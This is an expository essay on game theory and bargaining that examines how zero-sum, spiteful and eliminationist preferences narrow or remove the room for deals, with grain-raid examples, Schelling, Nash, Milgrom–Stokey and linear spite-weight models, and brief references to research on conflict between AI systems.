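# Zero-Sum and Destructive Preferences as a Barrier to Trade

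## What a trade requires, and four kinds of hostile aim

Two agents can make a deal only if some outcome is better for both than no deal. Such an outcome usually exists, because people value things differently and can swap. The exceptions come from zero-sum preferences, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and destructive preferences, where one agent wants the other harmed or dead more than it wants anything the other could offer. Game theorists and moral philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers who study possible conflicts between advanced AI systems have also taken it up.

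Suppose agent A wants agent B gone, and B offers A something in exchange for being left alone. A will accept only if it wants what B offers more than it wants B gone. Whether B has such a thing to offer depends on why A wants B gone. A might hate B, or it might want the land B lives on. It might be satisfied if B moved to the next valley, or only if B were dead.

### What counts as a deal

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and its preferences over gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. For example, if someone is indifferent between getting a Buick for certain and a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, the Buick's number is halfway between the other two. The mathematician John Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining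 Problem* that multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences unchanged. We therefore can't tell which of two agents wants something more by comparing their utility functions.

In Nash's illustration, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If they swap, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, each on his own scale. If they reach no deal, each keeps what he has. This no-deal outcome is their fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The swap is a Pareto improvement on the fallback, meaning that it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, each judged by its own preferences. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to the fallback. Bill and Jack have nine goods between them,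 which allow many such deals. Nash's solution is the one that leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5 better off.

*Bargaining*, a chapter of mathematics notes hosted by Queen Mary University of London, formally defines a bargaining problem as a pair (F, d). F is the set of feasible outcomes, each written as a pair of utilities, and d is the outcome in F that results if the players fail to agree. The bargaining range is then the part of F that is better than d for both players, and if it is empty, they have nothing to trade.

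Bill and Jack's fallback is harmless because Nash considered only situations in which neither man can affect the other's well-being without his consent. A, however, can do B serious harm without B's consent. Suppose A and B have ten sacks of grain each, and A will raid B if they don't make a deal. The raid uses up two of A's sacks, burns five of B's, gives A the other five and kills B. A ends with 13 sacks. B, which we assume for now cares only about the grain it holds, ends with none.

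Suppose that A also wants only grain, and that B offers t sacks for peace. A would have 10 + t sacks under the deal and 13 after a raid, so A accepts any offer above 3. B would have 10 − t sacks under the deal and 0 after a raid, so B will give any amount below 10. The bargaining range is therefore strictly between 3 and 10 sacks. A deal at exactly 3 is still a Pareto improvement, since B survives with seven sacks and A loses nothing, but A has no reason to prefer it to the raid.

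A bargaining range does not guarantee a deal. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk about artificial general intelligence, Jesse Clifton calls a conflict costly when another outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He traces such conflicts between rational agents mainly to hidden information, promises that nobody can enforce, and miscoordination. A might take B's five sacks and raid anyway, and B might refuse to pay because it sees that coming. In all these cases, the parties fail to reach a deal that exists. Destructive preferences make these failures more likely by narrowing the bargaining range, and at the extreme they eliminate it, so no deal is possible.

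### Harm as an end and harm as a means

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that causing pain gains nothing directly and that, sport and revenge aside, its only purpose is to change somebody's behavior. A kidnapper wants the ransom and endangers the hostage to get it. This is harm as a means. Threats belong in this category, because an agent that makes a threat declares that it will do harm unless the other side meets a demand, but would rather get its way than do the harm. Schelling adds that such coercion works only between parties whose interests are not absolutely opposed. If the victim's pain were our greatest delight, he writes, "we would just proceed to hurt and to frustrate each other."

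Spite is wanting another agent's loss for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. For example, a vengeful agent may wish harm only on those it thinks have wronged it, and another agent may wish harm only on members of some group. The post distinguishes vengefulness from punishment that serves a purpose, such as deterring future offences, though the two can look identical to an observer.

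One way to tell whether A wants harm as a means or as an end is to ask what A would do if it could get everything the harm was supposed to bring without causing it. A would stop if the harm was only a means, but not if it was an end, because the offer leaves out the harm itself.

The test can reveal room for trade even where an aim looks like hatred. Schelling reports that Genghis Khan, early in his career, followed a Mongol creed that the defeated could never become friends, so the victor had to kill them to be safe. A people who could have guaranteed his safety would therefore have had something to offer him in exchange for their lives. Later, perhaps without liking the defeated any better, he found a use for live captives and marched them ahead of his army so that anyone who resisted would hit them first.

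### The same raid with four motives

Now keep the grain and the raid as they are and change only what A wants. The table gives A's utility for the raid and for a deal in which B pays t sacks. It then gives the smallest payment A would take, and the cost at which A would give up the raid even if B paid nothing. (At the start the raid costs two sacks.)

| What A wants | Utility if A raids | Utility if B pays t | Payment A needs | Cost at which A gives up an unpaid raid |
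|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact opposite of what B wants | 0 | t − 10 | None that B would make | None |
| Grain, and B's loss at half weight | 13 | 5 + 1.5t | More than 5⅓ sacks | 10 sacks |
| B's elimination and nothing else | 1 | 0 | None | None |
| Grain only | 13 | 10 + t | More than 3 sacks | 5 sacks |

In the top row, A and B have exactly opposite preferences, including over gambles, which is the precise meaning of "zero-sum". A's utility does not depend on its own grain, so A is not deterred if the raid uses up more of it. At most, A holds back for a while to save the supplies it needs to complete the raid. Offering A something valuable also fails, because if B would rather make the payment than be raided, A would rather raid.

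Ordinary rivalry can still leave room for trade. In *Non-tuism*, the philosopher Donald Hubin (1991) imagines two people who each want a higher income and more advanced degrees than the other. Only one of them can win each contest. But if one cares more about winning on income and the other about winning on degrees, each can concede the contest that matters less to them, and both will be better off.

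An agent with partial spite wants B's loss among other things. Its spite weight, s, is how many units of its own material gain it would give up to take one unit from B. In the table s is one half, so A would sacrifice half a sack to deprive B of a whole one. Such an agent does less harm when harming B requires a larger sacrifice, but it will give up much more than an A that wants only grain. It keeps raiding until its sacrifice reaches ten sacks, which is everything it has in store. B can still get it to stop, but has to offer more. Clifton places preferences like this on a spectrum, and the further along it agents are, the fewer outcomes they prefer to conflict. At the far end is pure spite, where an agent cares only about the other's loss, which he thinks is quite unlikely.

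If A aims to eliminate B, only B's non-existence will satisfy it. A gets no satisfaction from B's poverty or pain, and it cares about its own losses only where they affect its chance of success. B has nothing to offer, because B would be trading to survive. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960) treats a war of complete extermination as the only kind of war in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed. That is right only if the exterminator cares about nothing else, and most would also like to keep their own soldiers alive. If A puts a finite value on B's absence and also wants grain, enough grain would persuade it to spare B, though B may not own that much. And if A only wants B out of the valley, B can offer to leave.

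The last row is the A of the first calculation, an indifferent agent whose goals give no weight, positive or negative, to B's welfare or existence. B is in its way or has something it can use. Schelling's example is the killing of American Indians because they stood in the way or because somebody wanted their land. He calls this unilateral force, and notes that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. In writing about AI, the standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined system whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which values everything else as a means to that goal.

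With the figures in the table, an indifferent A is the easiest of the four to deal with. It stops raiding once a raid would lose it five sacks, and it will accept four sacks not to raid. But those figures assume that a raid wastes half of B's grain. If A could take all ten sacks with no loss or waste, it would end with 20. B could match that only by handing over everything it has, so it could no more buy A off than if A hated it.

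### What the ill will is aimed at

So far, "harm" has covered several different aims. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle distinguishes anger from hatred by their aims. An angry man wants the offender to suffer and to feel it, while a hater wants his victim to cease to exist and does not mind whether he feels anything. Aristotle adds that anger can fade with time or turn to pity, but hatred does neither. An angry A needs B alive, at least for a while, because the dead feel nothing. B might therefore offer some penance that it would find painful but still prefer to death, whereas it has no such offer to make if A hates it.

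Hubin draws a related distinction between indifference to whether other people get what they want, indifference to their well-being, and indifference to the people themselves. Ill will divides in much the same way. A may begrudge B its material holdings, the satisfaction of its preferences, or its existence.

Suppose A cares only that B should have no grain, and B values its life as well as its sacks. If B hands over all ten sacks, it has no grain, just as it would after the raid, so A is no worse off and B is alive. If the raid had any chance of failing, A is better off with the deal. So a deal is possible even with pure spite, if its target is narrow. Now suppose A wants B's preferences frustrated, whatever they are, which is how both Clifton and the post on spiteful AIs define the motive. B's relief at surviving is then a loss to A, and if A cares about nothing else, the deal is no longer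 possible. If A objects to B's existence, handing over the grain doesn't give A what it wants.

### Mutual unconcern in the theory of trade

Much of the theory of trade avoids these complications by assuming that the parties take no interest in each other's fortunes. In *No Need for Morality*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1982) states this assumption for the perfectly competitive market. He writes that utility functions must be strictly independent, so that no person gains or loses simply from the utilities of others, and calls this mutual unconcern. He notes that the market strictly requires only a weaker condition, the economist Philip Wicksteed's "non-tuism", under which people are unconcerned with the interests of those they exchange with. Under this and several other conditions, economists can prove that free exchange ends at a point where nobody could do better without somebody else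 doing worse. If A is spiteful, every sack B grows in its own field makes A worse off, so the condition fails and the proof no longer applies.

Gauthier kept the assumption in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive moral rules from what rational individuals would agree to. *Morals by Agreement, Perfect Competition, Perfect Monopoly and the Market* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes his defence that people show little positive fellow-feeling beyond the ties of blood and friendship. That is a fair reason not to rely on kindness, but it doesn't justify excluding hatred, as the assumption also does.

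Nash's framework allows a wider range of preferences, since a utility function can represent a desire for B's ruin as well as a desire for pens. But Nash considers only cases in which both parties could gain. Hubin remarks that a bargaining theory can still give an answer when they can't, but the only plausible one is the no-agreement outcome, which nobody would naturally call a bargain. He thinks defenders of a theory like Gauthier's should accept the implication that there are no moral restrictions between such parties, rather than work out what the parties would have agreed to with different preferences.

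The indifferent agent differs from the others here because Gauthier's ideal trader is also indifferent to the people he deals with. That trader is harmless because his market already excludes force and fraud, whereas A has accepted no such rule and can raid.

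## Exactly opposed preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, gave a central place to contests between two players in which one wins exactly what the other loses. Bacharach's *Zero-Sum Games* (2018), a dictionary entry for economists, gives the standard definition. Two players each have a finite list of strategies, and a table shows each player's expected utility for every pair of strategies. The game is zero-sum if the two numbers in every cell add up to zero. The players then have exactly opposed preferences, and Bacharach concludes that "there is nothing for them to cooperate about."

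### Why the sum means nothing

The name "zero-sum" is misleading because rescaling one player's utilities in either of the ways Nash described changes the sum but not the player's preferences. Abram Demski shows this in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* with matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each call heads or tails simultaneously. Alice wins if the calls match, and Bob wins if they differ.

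| Version of the game | Calls match (Alice, Bob) | Calls differ (Alice, Bob) | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gets 1, loser gets 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Subtract ½ from both players | ½, −½ | −½, ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Subtract 1 from Alice only | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Multiply Alice's original numbers by 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 and 1 |

All four rows describe the same game. The third looks unfair to Alice only if the numbers are read as money, since she can only lose and Bob can only win. In the last row, the two players' numbers don't add up to a constant, although each player's preferences are the same as in the other rows.

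If each outcome of a zero-sum game is plotted as a point, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, all the points lie on a straight line that slopes downward. Bob's utility equals c − k times Alice's, where k is positive. Rescaling can shift the line or change its steepness, but it can't bend the line or make it slope upward, which would mean the players had identical preferences. Matching pennies has only two distinct results, and two points always lie on some line, so the straightness matters only in games with three or more distinct results.

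Demski also warns against confusing utilities with resources. People call theft and elections zero-sum because they transfer property or power without creating any. But suppose A and B have 20 sacks of grain to divide, and each would rather have 10 for certain than toss a coin for all 20. Their preferences are not exactly opposed, because both prefer the even split, even though the amount of grain is fixed. One reader of Demski's post suggested saying "zero-sum in" and then naming the resource, which avoids the mistake.

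### From opposed preferences to a straight line

Bacharach's definition starts from payoffs that sum to zero. Another approach starts from preferences and requires that whenever one player prefers outcome A to outcome B, the other prefers B to A. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive. If the requirement also covers every gamble over the outcomes, the outcomes must lie on a straight line when the two players' utilities are plotted against each other.

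Suppose A's favourite outcome has the number 1 and its least favourite has 0. For any outcome X in between, there is some probability p at which A is indifferent between X and a gamble that yields its favourite with probability p and its least favourite otherwise. A's number for X is therefore p. B must also be indifferent between X and this gamble, because if B preferred one of them, A would have to prefer the other. On B's scale, A's favourite is 0 and A's least favourite is 1, so the gamble and X are both worth 1 − p to B. A's and B's numbers therefore add up to 1 for every outcome.

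But players who randomize separately can't produce every gamble. Alice and Bob can each toss a coin, but without a common signal they can't arrange to both play heads half the time and both play tails the other half. Robert Aumann claimed in a 1987 survey of game theory that opposition over the gambles players can produce separately is already enough, and other authors had relied on the same idea since the 1950s. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou said that nobody had published a proof, and gave two.

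One of their proofs compares a table of A's gains with a table of B's losses, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under strict competition, the two tables have their highest entries in the same cells, and likewise their lowest. Suppose the tables differ elsewhere, and pick the cell where they differ most. The players can mix the strategies behind a highest cell and a lowest cell until A's expected gain equals its gain in the chosen cell. A is then indifferent between the mixture and that cell, so B must be too. The tables therefore differ by as much on average over the mixture as they do in the chosen cell. But the mixture gives some weight to a highest cell, where the tables agree, so the average difference must be smaller than the largest one. This is a contradiction, so the tables must be identical.

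*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser 2024) extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies. For trade, this means that if two enemies are opposed over everything they could bring about by randomizing separately, they can't both gain by agreeing on a joint coin toss either, because their pairs of payoffs all lie on one downward-sloping line, and any average of those pairs lies on it too.

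### Why no deal can beat the fallback

When two agents have exactly opposed preferences, any deal that one prefers to the fallback is worse than the fallback for the other. No deal can therefore be a Pareto improvement on the fallback, so the bargaining range is always empty. The same argument works for any two outcomes, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change from it can help one agent without hurting the other.

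Offering a payment doesn't help when preferences are exactly opposed, because the payment is part of the outcome. This also means that trade is ruled out only if the agents' preferences are opposed over everything they could offer each other. Schelling notes that when the same players face two contests, they can still have room to negotiate even if their preferences are exactly opposed in each, unless the lines plotting their payoffs in the two contests have the same slope.

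For example, suppose A and B are fighting over two fields. The northern field is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and the southern field is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they were fighting over only one field, they would have nothing to negotiate. With both fields in dispute, they can agree that A gets the north and B gets the south, which is worth 3 to each. A coin toss for both fields would be worth only 2 to each on average. Hubin's rivals over income and degrees were in the same position.

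### What each side does instead

Since the agents have no deal to make, each looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this maximin, because the agent picks the strategy whose minimum result is highest.

Suppose B keeps six sacks of grain in a barn and four in a cellar. B can guard only one store, and A can raid only one. B loses all the grain in the raided store if it is unguarded and none if it is guarded. A wants B to lose as many sacks as possible, B wants to lose as few as possible, and both judge a gamble by the average number of sacks lost.

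If A always raids the barn, B will guard it and lose nothing. But suppose A chooses at random, raiding the barn 40% of the time and the cellar 60%. If B guards the barn, it loses the four sacks in the cellar 60% of the time, an average of 2.4. If it guards the cellar, it loses the six in the barn 40% of the time, which is also 2.4. A can therefore guarantee that B loses an average of 2.4 sacks, and B can guarantee that it loses no more than that by randomly guarding the barn 60% of the time and the cellar 40%. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal when two players with exactly opposed preferences each have finitely many strategies and can choose among them at random.

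B can offer A t sacks in exchange for no raid. A accepts only if t is more than 2.4, and B offers t sacks only if t is less than 2.4. At exactly 2.4, neither gains from the deal.

In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues quote Aumann's view that two-person zero-sum games are one of the few areas of social science with a fairly sharp, unique prediction. They find that payoffs need not be unique in their many-player version. The argument against deals also applies only to two players, because when there are three, two may gain at the third's expense.

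Schelling describes maximin play as "a completely unilateral affair." B doesn't need to talk to the raider, or even know who it is. Randomizing also prevents communication, since an agent that leaves its choice to chance has no intention for the other to discover. In most bargaining, by contrast, an agent can gain by binding itself in advance, as when a buyer makes a final offer that it can't raise later. Here that would be a mistake, because if B binds itself to guard the barn and A finds out, A will raid the cellar and B will lose four sacks instead of an average of 2.4.

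Promises are useless between enemies with exactly opposed preferences for the same reason that deals are. Schelling's example of a useful promise is one made by a witness to a criminal who would otherwise kill him. If the witness can bind himself to keep quiet, he lives, and the criminal is safe without committing a murder. But if their preferences were exactly opposed, any promise that made the witness better off would leave the criminal worse off than killing him, so the criminal would not accept it.

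Threats also fail, as Schelling's remark about coercion implies. If B refuses a demand, A already prefers the response that is worst for B, so committing to any other response would make B better off. A can only state what it will do anyway, which Schelling would call a warning.

### A truce between enemies who rank outcomes oppositely

Two agents can rank outcomes in opposite orders without having exactly opposed preferences. Suppose a conflict between A and B can end in victory for A, a truce, or victory for B. A ranks these outcomes in that order, and B ranks them in reverse. Each values its own victory at 1 and its defeat at 0. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, so the fight is worth 0.5 to each. What they can agree on depends on how much each values the truce.

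| Truce to A | Truce to B | Fight to each | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Both prefer the truce |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A prefers the fight, B the truce |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Both prefer the fight |

In the top row, A has no goodwill towards B and still likes B's defeat best, but it won't risk its own defeat unless its chance of victory is above 80%. B feels the same, so if they would otherwise fight, they can make a deal. In the bottom row, each side thinks half a victory is hardly better than none, like two claimants to a throne who are offered joint rule. If they now have a truce, both would gain by replacing it with a fight, or with a coin toss for the throne if they could make the loser honour the result. The middle row is the only one in which they have nothing to agree on, and the only one in which the three outcomes lie on a straight line.

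The two values of the truce add up to 1.6, 1 and 0.4 in the three cases. The sum is meaningful here because both scales run from 0 to 1 between the same two outcomes. If it is more than 1, there are some odds at which both sides would rather stop than fight. With values of 0.8 and 0.8, both would rather stop whenever A's chance of victory is between 20% and 80%, but at 90% A would rather fight.

Schelling observed in a 1960 footnote that people who disagree completely about the ranking of outcomes may still have room to cooperate if they can use chance. Khan and colleagues likewise warn that players with opposed preferences over outcomes that are certain do not always have opposed preferences once gambles are added. Some authors nevertheless define strict competition by the ranking of certain outcomes alone. Adler and colleagues dismiss that definition as "of no interest", which is fair if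 the aim is to characterize zero-sum games. But the additional games it includes matter for whether two enemies can make a deal, since some of them allow a deal that the opposite rankings do not reveal.

### Bets between opposed agents

So far, A and B have agreed on the odds of every gamble. Now suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, while B thinks it is 40%. They can make a bet in which A gains one unit of utility and B loses one if it rains, and the reverse happens if it doesn't. A expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and B expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so both accept, even though one will gain exactly what the other loses.

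A and B can both expect to gain from the bet only because they assign different probabilities to rain. If the probability of rain is p, the bet is worth 2p − 1 to A and 1 − 2p to B, which is the same amount with the opposite sign. Someone who thought rain was 55% likely would value the bet at 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The bet creates nothing for them to share, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

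A war can be a bet of this kind. Suppose each side values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a truce at 0.5. If A thinks its own chance of victory is 70% and B thinks A's chance is only 40%, the fight is worth 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B, so both turn down the truce. If the two estimates were swapped, the fight would be worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B, and both would welcome the truce. Enemies with exactly opposed preferences can therefore make peace if each is pessimistic enough about its own chances.

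But B might wonder why A is willing to make peace. Perhaps A knows that its army is weaker than it looks, in which case B should fight. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, study this suspicion among traders who start from a position that no trade could improve for everyone and then receive private information. The traders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, and they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state of the world. Milgrom and Stokey prove that if it is common knowledge that all the traders are willing to make a trade, they must all be indifferent between making it and not making it. Common knowledge means that everybody knows that everybody is willing, everybody knows that everybody knows this, and so on. If the traders are all strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

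Two exactly opposed agents who begin with the same beliefs always meet the condition on the starting position, since no deal can make both better off. The core of the proof in their case is that A's expected gain from the bet equals B's expected loss when averaged over all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. The two therefore can't both expect to gain in all of these situations.

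Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. If an event happens, B pays A a dollar, and if it doesn't, A pays B. There is also a signal, numbered from 1 to 5, that is statistically related to the event. Both agents know these chances:

| Signal | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

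Agent A can't tell a signal of 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and agent B can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. A knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely. B knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely. If neither reasons further, both take the bet.

If they go on, the bet loses its appeal. B would refuse at signal 1, where it knows the event is 80% likely. So when A sees "1 or 2" and B accepts, A can infer that the signal is 2, which is bad for A, and refuses. Likewise, A would refuse at signal 5, so when B sees "4 or 5" and A accepts, B can infer that the signal is 4, which is bad for B, and refuses. That leaves only signal 3, where the event is 50% likely and the bet is worth nothing to either agent. If they are even slightly risk-averse, they won't make it. The economist Milton Harris named this result after Groucho Marx, who joked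 that he wouldn't join any club that would accept him.

The same reasoning rules out a bet if A and B disagree about the rain because one has seen a better forecast, but not if they simply started with different opinions. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows such differences of opinion, but it assumes that traders start from a position where no trade could make everyone better off. Since A and B would both expect to gain from betting, the theorem applies only after they have made the bet.

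Economists disagree about how often people have such unexplained differences of opinion. *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information* (Halevy 1998) describes the doctrine, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, that people with the same information and training should arrive at the same probabilities. It also raises the objection that economists let tastes differ freely and could do the same for initial beliefs. According to work Halevy cites, trade can also occur if each agent slightly doubts that the other is rational. Some explanation is needed, because much real trading is speculative. An agent should still be wary of a deal with an exactly opposed enemy, because the enemy's willingness to sign is evidence that the deal is bad for the agent.

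### How little it takes to break the opposition

In the example of the barn and the cellar, if A slightly dislikes the night march to B's farm, it might give up a tenth of a sack to stay at home. B doesn't care whether A marches. The raid is then worth only 2.3 sacks to A, while avoiding it is still worth 2.4 to B, so both would agree to any payment in between. Their preferences would stay exactly opposed only if B wanted A to suffer the march and valued that at exactly a tenth of a sack.

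A range of a tenth of a sack is so narrow that a little mistrust could easily prevent the deal. But the range exists, and it widens as the losses from fighting grow. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling writes that bargaining requires some common interest, "if only in the avoidance of mutual damage." This is why he treats strikes and most wars as bargaining. A strike that bankrupts the employer does not succeed for the workers, and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place.

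The idea is less obvious than it sounds. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, who had been a prominent Marxist economist and later a defence minister in Britain's Labour government. Strachey knew that enemies could have common interests, but had assumed these were separable from the conflict itself. He had not understood that the conflict could be non-zero-sum until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

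Schelling illustrates this with chess. In the ordinary game, the players have nothing to bargain over. If each player is rewarded for the pieces they have left at the end as well as for those they capture, they are still opponents, but both lose something when they exchange queens, so they have a reason to bargain.

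## Partial spite and the price of a deal

Most ill will falls short of exact opposition. In the simplest model of partial spite, A weighs B's loss against its own gain at a fixed rate. If a deal changes A's holdings by x sacks and B's by y sacks, it is worth x − sy to A, where s is A's spite weight, as before. B may be spiteful too, with spite weight r, so the deal is worth y − rx to B. Making no deal is worth 0 to both.

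In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Edgeworth (1881) first used the formula to describe goodwill. He observed that between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian there may be people for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In a footnote he imagined two traders, each of whom maximizes his own pleasure plus some fraction of the other's. As their sympathy grows, the range of bargains they might reach shrinks towards the one that gives the greatest total pleasure. This is because each extra unit of goods gives a trader less pleasure than the last, so a sympathetic trader who has nearly everything would rather give some back.

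Edgeworth's footnote deals only with sympathy, but putting a minus sign before his fraction makes it a spite weight. In 1973 the economist Geoffrey Brennan used "malice" for a distaste for other people's income and reserved "envy" for the case in which each further unit of the other person's income hurts more than the one before. In Brennan's terms, the linear model describes malice without envy, because A minds B's hundredth sack exactly as much as the first.

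### When a profitable deal pleases both

Suppose A and B could harvest ten more sacks by digging a ditch together. If A takes x sacks, B gets 10 − x. A wants the deal if x is more than s(10 − x), that is, if x is above 10s/(1 + s). B wants it if 10 − x is more than rx, that is, if x is below 10/(1 + r). Some division satisfies both conditions exactly when the product of the two spite weights, s times r, is less than 1.

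| A's weight | B's weight | Product | Sacks for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.33 to 6.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.67 to 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.74 to 5.26 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None |

To see why the product rs matters, suppose that B gains one sack. A will accept this only if it gains more than s sacks itself. A gain of s sacks for A bothers B as much as losing rs sacks of its own. If rs is less than 1, B's own sack outweighs the annoyance, and giving A slightly more than s sacks will satisfy them both. If rs is more than 1, any gain large enough to satisfy A leaves B worse off than with no deal.

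The condition doesn't require comparing A's feelings with B's. Counting B's holdings in half-sacks halves A's weight and doubles B's, so the product of the two weights stays the same.

In the third row, A hates B enough to give up two of its own sacks to deprive B of one, and they can still agree to dig the ditch. But A must get at least two-thirds of the harvest to make up for its dislike of B's gain. A therefore gets a larger share by being spiteful, which gives a milder agent a reason to pretend to be spiteful.

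When the product is below 1, every deal that both agents welcome leaves both with more grain. If A gained sacks and B lost some, a spiteful B would dislike both changes. Such agents make ordinary trades, though they accept fewer divisions of the proceeds.

Two agents may fail to reach a deal even if each would accept some gain for the other. Benjamin (2010), in *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange*, describes a property called joint-monotonicity, which nearly all existing models of altruism and fairness share. An agent has this property if, from any starting point, it prefers some alternative that gives both sides more. A linear spiteful agent also has it, however large its weight, because it will accept a small gain for the other side if its own is large enough. But if both weights are 2, A and B each insist on more than two-thirds of the harvest, so no split satisfies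 both.

### Agreeing to lose

If the product of the weights is exactly 1, B's weight is 1/s. The deal is then worth y − x/s to B, which is A's value, x − sy, divided by −s. Their preferences are therefore exactly opposed, even though each wants grain for itself. Suppose A's weight is 2 and B's is 0.5. If A gets twice as many sacks as B, neither cares whether they dig the ditch. Under any other split, one wants to dig it and the other doesn't.

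When the product of the two weights is above 1, the agents can again both gain from a deal, but the deal is to destroy goods. Suppose A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, and they agree that A will burn one sack of its own grain and B will burn 0.8 of a sack of its own. A loses 1 and gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from B's loss, so it is 0.6 better off. B loses 0.8 and gets 1 from A's loss, so it is 0.2 better off. For each sack A burns, both are better off if B burns more than half a sack but less than a whole one.

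This is a trade in losses, and as in other trades, each side has to trust the other to do its part. Each wants the other to burn grain but would rather keep its own. If B burned its share and A didn't, A would be 1.6 better off instead of 0.6. A war that does heavy damage to both sides could likewise suit both, so a mediator who counted only the damage would be offering them a peace that neither wanted.

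Heidhues and Riedel's *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?* describes a "hateful society" of two people. Each person's utility is their own material payoff minus twice the other's, so the product of their weights is 4. Consuming nothing is then a Pareto-optimal outcome. If they divided the available goods equally, each would have a material payoff of ½ and a utility of ½ − 1 = −½, compared with 0 if they consumed nothing.

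Even if the goods were indestructible, both people could still end up with a utility of 0. In the example, each of the two goods is useless without the other, like left and right shoes, so this would happen if one person took all of the first and the other took all of the second.

Heidhues and Riedel consider the case "somewhat pathological". They exclude it by assuming that everyone is better off when everyone's material well-being rises in the same proportion. They prove that, under this assumption, if an outcome is Pareto-optimal, no other feasible outcome makes everyone materially better off. But the assumption also excludes some cases in which the two sides would not agree to destroy goods. Suppose A and B each have a weight of one half, and A has 10 sacks while B has 30. A's utility is 10 − 15 = −5, and doubling both stores would lower it to −10, which violates the assumption. Yet B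 would refuse to halve both stores, and the two could still find profitable deals.

### What it costs to buy off a hater

The fallback so far has been peace. Now suppose that A will attack unless B pays, and that only A is spiteful. The attack costs B an amount L and A an amount c, so it is worth sL − c to A. If B pays p instead, A gains p and also enjoys B's loss of p, so the payment is worth (1 + s)p to A. A therefore accepts if

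p > (sL − c)/(1 + s).

B will pay anything less than L. The difference between L and A's minimum is (L + c)/(1 + s), the total damage of an attack divided by 1 + s. This is positive for any finite spite weight s, so the bargaining range is not empty. The table uses L = 100 and c = 10.

| A's weight | Payment A needs | Left for B to save | Cost at which A gives up an unpaid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
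| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 50 |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 4 | 78 | 22 | 400 |
| 9 | 89 | 11 | 900 |
| 99 | 98.9 | 1.1 | 9,900 |

The formula also covers attacks that leave the attacker with a net gain, in which case c is negative. For the original raid, with c = −3, L = 10 and a weight of one half, it gives (5 + 3)/1.5 = 5⅓ sacks, as in the earlier table.

The price approaches 100 but never exceeds it, because spite makes the payment itself more attractive to A. At a weight of 4, each sack that B hands over is worth five to A, one for the grain and four for B's loss. A gift is therefore more effective if B loses something by giving it. At this weight, 78 sacks of B's own grain are enough, but advice that took no grain from B would have to be worth 390 sacks to A.

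B can also lower the price by preparing for an attack. If B builds a wall that adds ten to A's cost of attacking, the price falls by five at a weight of 1 but only by two at a weight of 4. If B hides some of its grain so that it would lose ten less in an attack, the price falls by five at a weight of 1 and by eight at a weight of 4. Hiding grain therefore lowers the price more than building a wall when the weight is above 1, and less when it is below 1.

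If B is spiteful as well, paying is more painful because it enriches A, and B will pay only up to (L − rc)/(1 + r). At a weight of r = 0.2 this limit is 81.7, which is still enough for an A that needs 78. At r = 0.5 it falls to 63.3, and B would rather suffer the attack than pay 78. The least A will accept equals the most B will pay when sr = 1, so the condition for buying peace is the same as the condition for digging a ditch. One-sided hatred is therefore much less of an obstacle than mutual hatred, because if B bears A no ill will, r is 0 and sr stays below 1 however spiteful A is.

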